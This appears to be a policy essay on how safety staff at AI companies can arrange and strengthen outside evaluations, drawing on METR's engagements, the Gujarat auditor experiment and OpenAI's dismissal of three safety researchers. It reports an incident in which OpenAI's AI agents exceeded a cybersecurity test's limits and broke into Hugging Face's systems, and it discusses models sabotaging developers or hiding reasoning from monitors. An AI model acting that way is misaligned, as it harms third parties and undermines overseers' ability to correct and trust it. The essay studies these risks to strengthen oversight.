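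The six-day investigation at OpenAI fell well short of that. An incident can thus bring outsiders in quickly without giving them the access they need. A champion is more likely to get them that access if the request is ready beforehand, with a named evaluator, a list of the records that staff must preserve, and some idea of who can approve access to the model. In the first days after a breach, lawyers and security engineers will have many reasons to keep outsiders away, some of them valid.

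The incident can also come from the testing itself. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found cases where its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes lower a model's safeguards so that evaluators can see what it is capable of. OpenAI concluded that companies and evaluators needed to work together more. An executive who already disliked outside testing could just as easily conclude that it was dangerous, so a champion would need to show that the evaluator's security was good enough.

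The larger problem with waiting for an incident is that it only works after something has gone wrong. It also directs attention to the failure that just happened, which may not be the one safety staff worry about most.

### Holding executives to a public promise

On 12 September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators whatever other companies did. He had been under pressure that week after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction, a warning that former colleagues echoed. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Amodei promised to give the evaluators desks and access badges, show them the company's training and safety procedures, and let them publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support within hours.

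The order of events suggests that Coxon's resignation helped bring about the promise, although Amodei may have been planning it already. If it did help, an employee got outside scrutiny by giving up their job, which nobody can do twice. Those who stay have an easier task. They can quote the promise in meetings, ask who is responsible for carrying it out, and point out that reporters will check. Karnofsky thinks the prospect of embarrassment and annoyed leaders is a strong incentive even when there is no formal penalty for missing a goal. Anthropic began giving a METR team continuing access the following month.

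Amodei's promise was unusually specific, which makes it easier for employees to hold the company to it. Around the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety, the British government and the press reported that leading companies had agreed to share models with the government's new institute before release, but the text from the session on safety testing contained no specific commitment to this. An employee who wanted to hold a company to the agreement would first have had to show that it existed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, later told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

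Even a clear promise can lapse. Ough's example is the Superalignment unit, which OpenAI announced in 2023 and dissolved within a year. A promise to employ people is perhaps easier to drop than one involving an outside organisation, because the organisation can complain, though only if its contract lets it speak.

### Laws, the White House accord and a standards body

Governments can require outside tests instead of leaving the decision to executives, though so far they have mostly requested them. OpenAI tests its models with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that this work led to concrete improvements in its systems. Refusing a government agency is awkward for a company, but Karnofsky thinks agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company's practices, so their findings may put little outside pressure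 on its leaders.

Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to a 31 December deadline for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before they know exactly what those standards require.

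Congress may go well beyond the compliance audits that Illinois requires. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make leading AI companies embed outside evaluators in their development process.

In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices US brokers. The talks therefore began before Coxon's resignation and the alarm that followed it. If such a body tested every advanced model, safety staff would no longer have to ask for tests. Much would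 depend on whether a company could release a model that had failed.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wanted common measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to outsiders who need to know, and a duty to fix what testers find. Without these, she warned, the evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". This is the main risk with compulsory testing, because a company that doesn't want to learn anything can satisfy a loosely written rule by hiring a competent auditor to answer a trivial question.

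### Publicity, customers and regulators

Companies have reasons to commission outside tests besides pressure from safety staff. Publicity is the easiest to document, because OpenAI says it invites outside experts partly to foster trust in its evaluations and safeguards, and it often includes summaries of their tests in its system cards. This motive explains launch-day tests fairly well, but it is less convincing for the monitoring exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which outsiders looked for weaknesses in the companies' own defences and publicly reported finding some. Even an unflattering report can make a company look open, but a company that mainly wanted good publicity would have easier ways to get it.

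Customer demand is a more speculative explanation. A bank or hospital might well prefer a model that outsiders have tested, but OpenAI's long account of why it uses outside testers doesn't mention customers. Other companies may have commercial reasons that they don't disclose.

Regulators probably matter more, at least since the summer of 2026. Ough suggests that Amodei's plan to embed evaluators might last because it could keep legislators from intervening. He is guessing at Amodei's thinking, but the timing fits, since OpenAI endorsed the House bill within days. An executive who expects compulsory testing has good reason to start early and help decide what form it takes.

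These explanations could still be true where an internal champion pushed for the test. The responsible-AI staff who asked in meetings what ProPublica would think were using their leaders' fear of publicity to get what they wanted, and safety staff can do the same with the fear of regulation. The claim about leverage depends on whether the company would have commissioned the same test if nobody inside had asked. Anthropic probably wouldn't have, since a staff member started the exercise there. Publicity and politics might well be enough to prompt a standard pre-deployment test in late 2026.

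### Does an obligation make the champion unnecessary?

A duty to test determines whether an outsider comes in, but it usually lets the company decide which model the outsider sees, how early, and with what help. The person who worked on the early METR collaboration proposed a rule that would give the company much less discretion. If at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR must have access too. Nobody would need to lobby for access under this rule, but someone would still have to tell METR which of the company's models was worth testing.

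Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the text of the RSP forces Anthropic's risk reports to be good. He says most of the effect of such policies depends on companies having some people who take them seriously. He thinks outside pressure might lead indifferent executives to hire such people, but only if it responds to what companies do and not just to their written policies. He also warns that safety-minded employees often do much of the work these policies create, which can take them away from more important problems. The same could happen to an employee who secures a compulsory audit.

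Even so, an obligation should usually help an employee who already champions outside testing. The employee can argue about how the company should meet the obligation, rather than asking executives for a favour. Karnofsky saw something similar after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025. When someone proposed loosening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

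The accord could give safety staff an opening like the one vague outside demands gave corporate privacy professionals. Until the standards arrive in January, the six companies need someone to define what a serious audit would cover. Where safety staff already have influence with the CEO, they can ask for an auditor who will test internal models and interview their developers. Elsewhere, the legal department will probably write the contract, and it has strong reasons to keep the audit narrow. The accord also requires the companies to form internal safety teams by January, so at some of them the people best placed to argue for a better audit may start work after the contract has been signed.

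## Choosing the evaluator and agreeing the terms

After a company agrees to an outside test, someone has to pick the evaluator and write down what it may see, ask and publish. Those choices largely determine how easily leaders can dismiss the result. An executive who dislikes a finding can say that the evaluator wanted to be hired again, saw only part of the data, or never examined the question that matters, and if the terms are poor, the executive may be right. Safety staff who have a say in the terms should plan for a result that leaders won't want to hear.

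### Who the evaluator is

Leaders can accuse a nonprofit such as METR of serving a cause, though they can't easily accuse it of raising an alarm to win more business. METR says openly that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that the world needs early warnings. An executive who already thinks safety staff exaggerate may take this as the same opinion coming from outside the company. METR's best answer is that it often clears models, which makes it more convincing when it refuses to clear one. In 2025 it judged that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of the kinds it examined, and it has since reached similar conclusions about several of Anthropic's models.

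A commercial firm doesn't look like a campaigner, but it usually wants the company to hire it again. This makes a clean result less reassuring and a warning more persuasive, because the firm risks losing income by giving one. A safety team that expects a test to go badly might do well to choose a commercial evaluator, provided the firm is willing to report what it finds.

A rival AI lab would have the skills and computing power, and nobody could plausibly say that its engineers don't understand frontier models. But the evaluated lab's leaders could treat any criticism as an attempt to slow down a competitor, and few companies would want to show a rival an unreleased model. Rivals are probably more useful for testing released models or sharing their methods with a neutral evaluator.

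A government institute can bring classified knowledge, and company leaders may worry that ignoring the institute will lead to regulation. Its independence from the company is usually clear, though recent events in the United States show that its independence from politicians is less certain.

### The American testing centre and the White House

The US testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A director who took over in April lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing.

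The centre's reporting lines then began to shift. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

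These accounts depend largely on anonymous officials, and neither shows that anyone changed a test result. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

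Both sides could be right, because White House involvement could both help and hurt safety staff. A CEO can't ignore the White House as easily as a small division of the Commerce Department. But a CEO with access to the president can also go over the testers' heads, which is much harder to do with a body whose findings don't pass through a politician's office. Executives might also dismiss a bad result as punishment for being out of favour. And while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether its conclusions have softened over time.

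One partial remedy is to use testers from more than one country. OpenAI already works with both the American and British institutes. If both raised the same concern, an executive would struggle to blame it on the politics of either government.

### Who pays

METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. Its funders include foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute, so METR and the institute are not entirely independent when they reach the same conclusion. METR also earns a little from giving technical help to the European AI Office. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before mid-August 2026.

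METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It disclosed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it used an estimated $400,000 worth at OpenAI's expense while investigating the Hugging Face breach. That is a lot for six days' work, but less than 1 per cent of what METR had recently raised, so METR could probably have paid for it itself.

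But METR also needed things it could not have bought. On its first visit, it could process 40 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a minute. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the limit to 400 million, which METR found very helpful with so much material. Only OpenAI could raise that limit, and only OpenAI can decide whether to invite METR in after the next incident. An evaluator that refuses fees avoids the simplest accusation of bias, but it can still depend on the company's goodwill.

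### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on whether this kind of dependence distorts results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required certain polluting plants to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their emissions. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains that an auditor may falsify its readings to keep a client. The state's pollution regulator recognised that the audits were unreliable and in 2009 looked for researchers to help reform them.

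The result was a two-year field experiment, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe. It covered 473 plants in two parts of the state. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 to choose and pay their auditors as before. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
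- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Independent agencies went back to a random selection of plants to check the readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. About 29 per cent of those audits wrongly put a plant's emissions within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by 80 per cent, according to 3ie, which supported the study. The plants also cut their pollution. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines requiring random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

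This is strong evidence that auditors tell the truth more often when the companies they audit don't control their income. It is less clear which of the changes mattered most, because the same plants got all of them. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the return visits.

The experiment applies most directly to the auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord. If each company picks and pays its own, an auditor that wants another contract will have much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. The experiment applies less closely to METR, which takes no fees and whose reputation depends on being right. But the companies still decide whether to give METR access, and random assignment would help with that even though a central pool of money wouldn't.

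The Gujarat rules would be hard to copy in AI. An inspector can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, and if the two readings differ greatly, something is wrong. A second evaluator could likewise rerun some of METR's tests, but could not so easily check METR's judgement that a model poses little risk. There are also far fewer qualified AI evaluators than pollution auditors, and each may understand some dangers much better than others, so random assignment could give a company an evaluator with the wrong expertise.

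A more realistic version would let someone other than the executives choose from a short list. Anthropic does part of this, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer when the company's policy requires an outside review. Companies could also pay into a common fund, and the body that runs it could have a second team repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about leverage inside a company, because the reports went to a regulator that could punish the plants. Before the reform, the regulator trusted the audits so little that it would not base strong penalties on them, and some plants asked a court to abolish the audits because nobody was using them. That fits the idea that a decision-maker ignores an auditor who isn't independent. But plant managers presumably cut their emissions because accurate reports made punishment more likely,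 not because the auditors gave them better arguments, so an AI executive who faces no regulator might ignore an equally honest report.

### Three sets of terms from the same evaluator

METR's terms have differed considerably between engagements, so comparing them shows what effect the terms have. In 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text METR published. OpenAI had also reviewed METR's earlier report on GPT-5. For the 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR kept the right to publish without the four companies' approval, as long as it left out non-public facts they had not cleared. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test.

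| | OpenAI evaluations, 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Hugging Face investigation, July to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and likely successors | AI agents working inside four companies | The agents' behaviour in one incident |
| Scope | Two main dangers, plus sabotage of the company in the GPT-5 evaluation | One danger, assessed across each company | Seven agreed questions, within dates that OpenAI set |
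| Main access | The models, their reasoning, and assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify | The most capable internal models, their reasoning, and non-public information | About 1,300 records of agents at work, their messages, and nine researchers, but not the main model |
| Time on site | None described | None for the main assessment | Two days planned, then two return visits, making six days |
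| Private findings | An interim report to OpenAI on GPT-5 | A separate report to each company | A fuller report to OpenAI |
| Control over publication | OpenAI approved the text | Companies approved non-public facts but not the text | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but not the scope and terms |
| Way out for the company | It could withhold approval | It could leave silently before approving any non-public facts | It could redact, but METR could still describe the engagement |

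METR was equally independent of the companies' money in all three cases, but the cases differed in how much it could learn and how much of that it could tell other people.

### Who sets the questions

A company can keep an evaluator's report from having much effect by agreeing only to questions whose answers won't require it to act. The Hugging Face investigation had some of this problem, even though its questions were sensible. Six of the seven closely matched questions METR had publicly proposed the day before the agreement. Those six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked METR to add the seventh, about whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour.

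The omissions were more important. METR had also wanted outside investigators to find out whether an incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but none of these questions was in scope. METR could not judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the planned repairs were adequate.

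Leaders would need those answers to decide whether to train or use a similar model. An OpenAI employee who wanted stricter safeguards could cite METR for a frightening account of what the agents did, but not for an opinion on the safeguards. An executive could accept every finding in the report and still say the company had already fixed the problem.

OpenAI also chose the dates METR could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the records it saw dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI had a sensible reason for ending the period on 13 July, the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. But there were further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems afterwards, which METR could not investigate. OpenAI's report, published the same day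 as METR's, covered the whole incident, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account alone for what happened outside METR's dates.

Evaluators sometimes narrow the questions themselves. When METR assessed GPT-5, it considered the risk that the model would sabotage the company running it. It left this risk out of its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, explaining that a convincing assessment might need much deeper cooperation with OpenAI. Limited access can lead an evaluator to drop a question that no one at the company has refused to answer.

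Safety staff can't always get the scope they want, but they can at least ask for a written list of what the evaluator did not examine and make sure leaders receive it with the findings. Otherwise a manager may assume the safeguards are fine because the findings don't mention them.

### What the evaluator sees, and for how long

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on statements from OpenAI. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company did not depend on the model for critical safety work. It also said it had shared any techniques known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR ran its own tests and read the model's reasoning, but it assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

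METR's reliance on OpenAI's assurances matters much more when METR finds that a model is safe than when it finds a danger. To conclude that a model is safe, METR has to rule out that the model hid its abilities or that METR failed to draw them out. OpenAI's assurances help it do that, so if one of them is false, the conclusion may no longer be justified. But if the model does something dangerous in METR's own test, OpenAI's leaders can't dismiss the result by pointing out that METR took the company's word about training. Poor access makes an evaluator less likely to find a problem, but it is a weaker reason to doubt a problem the evaluator has found.

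Assurances can also help safety staff a little. One of OpenAI's assurances was that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. Before making such a statement, a company ought to ask the people most likely to have contrary evidence, which gives any employee who has some an opportunity to object. This only works if the company asks them. METR acknowledged in its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

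The Hugging Face investigation shows unusually clearly what more time and data can do. OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit. METR started with about 80 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and got about 200 more on request. It then told OpenAI it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it didn't know how complete the records were. On 3 August it proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time and chose to go ahead with what METR already had.

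During its second visit, METR checked how much it was missing. It took a random sample of 100 of the agents' messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. It succeeded for only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that METR's transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the activity. It then invited METR back and supplied a much larger set, which METR estimates contained a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main communication channel.

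If METR had published after the two planned days, an executive could have correctly objected that it had missed most of what happened. By the end of August, that objection no longer held. METR says it substantially expanded and revised the report after each return visit, so the extra days improved its findings and made them easier to defend.

Another weakness was that the AI agents that did much of METR's reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which could make their conduct look better than it was. METR noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor's system or finding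 a way to run the model on OpenAI's premises.

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an executive who wants to keep an evaluator away from an unreleased model can cite both. It is better to have an answer ready before the evaluator asks for the model. METR restricts work on each non-public model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by an animal name even among themselves.

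### Who receives the report

A published report may reach executives too late or leave out too much. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, days before the company released the model. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. The private version was therefore more useful for persuading someone at OpenAI, provided the right people saw it.

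The terms should say who receives the evaluator's report. If it goes only to the employees who arranged the test, they have to take any bad news to their bosses themselves. An outside report may be more persuasive than their own results, but a manager can still ask them to wait, shorten the findings or combine them with more comforting evidence. Sending the full report to the CEO and the relevant board committee at the same time would prevent this. It would be especially useful at OpenAI, whose safety committee otherwise gets most of its information from management.

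Under this arrangement, an executive who first hears of a serious problem in front of the board may feel ambushed and blame the safety team, which would make the next test harder to arrange. Giving management a few days to correct factual errors is reasonable, as long as the board still gets the original version.

### Who controls publication

Letting the company remove material from an evaluator's report before publication can weaken the safety team's position. Executives can still read what was removed, but they have less to fear from a warning that nobody outside the company will see.

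How much a company removes varies. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, said the public GPT-5 evaluation left out details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to the interim report. He said none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions or tone. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed technical details about how it had trained and used the main model, along with some numbers and parts of METR's methods. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

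Besides deleting secrets, OpenAI commented on drafts, and METR changed their structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Many of these changes may have been improvements, because OpenAI knows its own systems and METR was writing quickly. But emphasis matters when safety staff want to use a report in an argument, because it is easier to show a busy executive a finding in the opening paragraph than the same finding in an appendix.

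The companies had less control over the Frontier Risk Report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. It did not need their permission to publish, which is an improvement on the 2025 terms. However, the companies could still remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR flagged these redactions only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without any note.

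METR also held back some criticism that nobody had asked it to remove. It says its need for good relationships with companies affected its decisions, and that in some cases it omitted an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". This might be ordinary good judgement, since a careful evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend. But METR mentions it while describing how its relationships with companies influenced the work, and outsiders can't see the claims to judge for themselves. METR deserves credit for the admission, which is also the clearest evidence that an evaluator can soften a report without taking a company's money or giving it a veto.

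An executive who receives such a report may not learn everything the evaluator suspected. Safety staff can reduce this problem by asking the evaluator to list its less certain concerns in the private version, separately from its conclusions. The company can then investigate those concerns without METR having to defend them in public.

When a company approves an evaluator's text, it may unintentionally make the criticism in it harder to dismiss than criticism it never had a chance to correct. Once OpenAI's lawyers have approved a critical sentence, its executives can hardly claim that the sentence is false. Unfortunately, a company that can approve sentences can also block them, and it is most likely to block the ones that would help its safety team most.

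An evaluator's staff can remain unable to speak freely after publication. METR's policy is that staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and should avoid sweeping statements about them. If an executive gives a misleading account of what METR found, a METR employee who knows it is misleading may be unable to say so publicly unless the evidence is already public. The policy is understandable, since companies would not share confidential information with evaluators who might reveal it. But it means the evaluator's right to correct the company's public statements has to be in the contract from the beginning.

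### Should evaluators accept restricted terms?

METR argues for accepting limits on an investigation because a limited one is much better than none. Without METR and Redwood, the public would have had only OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident. The outsiders arrived while OpenAI was still investigating, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and gave the company findings that informed its report. METR calls this an excellent precedent. It also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

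Sato makes a more modest defence of the GPT-5 terms, arguing that it was reasonable for OpenAI to review the text because METR never intended the public report to be robust, formal oversight. METR likewise says the Frontier Risk Report was "not designed to provide robust accountability". On this view, the early engagements were practice, and evaluators would get better terms by showing companies that they could handle sensitive information responsibly.

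Critics replied that the Hugging Face investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, limited the questions, could redact the results and could refuse to invite METR next time. The critics thought the company got credit for openness without giving up much control. A reader of METR's Frontier Risk Report made the same underlying complaint, writing that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator." Some critics of the investigation also thought three investigators were far too few for such a serious incident. One wanted a neutral body with access and editorial freedom like that of America's National Transportation Safety Board in accident investigations, and a law to compel unwilling companies to cooperate.

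The critics are right that these reports should reassure the public less than a truly independent investigation would. But readers know about most of the restrictions because METR insisted on describing them, and a company that only wanted a favourable headline would not have let outsiders return twice to fill gaps in their own work. The critics' objections also matter less for a finding that embarrasses the company. If METR reports something bad after OpenAI has had the chance to remove it, leaders cannot use the restrictions as an excuse to disbelieve it.

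The events of August also support METR's approach. METR had told OpenAI that it would go ahead with incomplete data only if it could clearly describe what was missing. Its second draft did so, and OpenAI invited it back to address those limitations. A company that must choose between supplying more data and publishing a report that says the data are inadequate has a good reason to supply more, though OpenAI may simply have wanted an accurate report.

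For that reason, the evaluator's right to describe the scope and limits of its work is probably the most important term to secure, more so than full control over the text. Such a description reveals few company secrets, so lawyers have little ground to refuse it. The right should also cover requests that the company turned down, as Barnes wanted, and any decision to end the engagement early. The silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report did not meet that last requirement.

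Evaluators would find it easier to insist on this if they all did. A company that dislikes METR's minimum terms can look for a less demanding evaluator, and it will probably find one, since six companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December.

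## Letting safety staff talk to the evaluators

Evaluators need employees to explain whatever a contract lets them see and to point out what is missing. For example, a company's documents may describe how it is supposed to monitor its AI agents, but an engineer who works on the monitoring may know that one research team has been running agents without it for weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Its examples are whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds to worrying behaviour, neither of which an evaluator can learn by testing the model alone.

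Evaluators already rely on such conversations. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Written answers are easier to check later, but the company has time to polish them. In an interview, an evaluator can follow up on a vague answer immediately. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help outside researchers because "they tell you what you're missing."

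Talking to evaluators can also help an employee whose warning had no effect. Suppose a junior researcher thinks a test is too easy, but their manager disagrees. If the researcher tells an outside evaluator, the evaluator can examine the test and raise the concern with executives as its own. The executives then have to answer an organisation that may publish a report, and the researcher's rank no longer matters much.

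A claim from safety staff won't carry much weight unless the evaluator checks it independently. The evaluator also has to be careful about how it asks, because when only four people know about a problem, a precise question can identify the person who raised it.

### Why companies restrict what staff may share

AI companies have good reasons not to let every employee decide what outsiders should know. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. An employee's description of an unfixed flaw in the company's monitoring may be exactly what an evaluator needs, but it would also help an attacker.

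Evaluators also work with several competing companies, and their staff know people at those companies socially. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A company can reasonably want to know whether its employees are talking to METR as part of an assessment or as friends, though these ties don't mean that anyone has leaked anything.

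In January, OpenAI (2026) published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation against employees who raise issues, including AI safety issues. Staff can report anonymously through a 24-hour Integrity Line. The company still forbids them to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and cites the technology's importance to national security. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier AI company.

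OpenAI's announcement lists four government agencies to which employees may report, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some of these reports may reach the board's audit committee. Neither route clearly covers an employee who wants to tell METR that a test is weak. A weak test isn't obviously a violation, METR isn't a government agency, and the conversation may well involve confidential information.

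### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The risk to employees became more concrete on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper said the dismissals concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

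Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He also studied how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, and had worked to find out why this had become harder with Astra-class models. According to his account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job," says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR.

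Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI and took part in the company's Hugging Face investigation. He was also working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports Balesni's account that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." Balesni believes the company really fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

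Wang, whom Forlini describes as a programme manager on the safety team, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She had previously led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. By her account, OpenAI said it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't finished doing so. According to Koch, Wang said she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

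On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They said that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get someone dismissed, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

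They denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring Astra. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. They feared the company might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

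### OpenAI's account and its gaps

OpenAI initially said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. In a statement on X on 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), it said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied retaliating, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

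OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three employees, involving a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to their communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Its public denial doesn't quite rule out a link, because a company could dismiss someone for sending METR the wrong document and truthfully say that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns.

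OpenAI has not said which policies each person broke, what information was involved or who received it, and it has not published the findings of its investigation. If OpenAI objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, the objection may have been to the content, the channel he used or a failure to get approval. He says the company gave him no more details. His job required him to talk to METR but didn't necessarily allow him to tell METR everything.

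METR should know what Korbak told it, but its policy on non-public information may keep it from settling the argument. None of the posts it lists from October and early November is about the dismissals. This puts employees who deal with evaluators in a poor position, because the outsider best able to confirm that their conversations were routine may have to stay silent.

The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI punished legitimate safety work. The reasons Korbak and Balesni report make this plausible, since both concern contact with outsiders. Wang's stated reason doesn't involve evaluators, but she too suspects a broader motive. She warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. But one or more of the three may have broken a clear rule. The three former employees and OpenAI all have an interest in defending their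 own actions.

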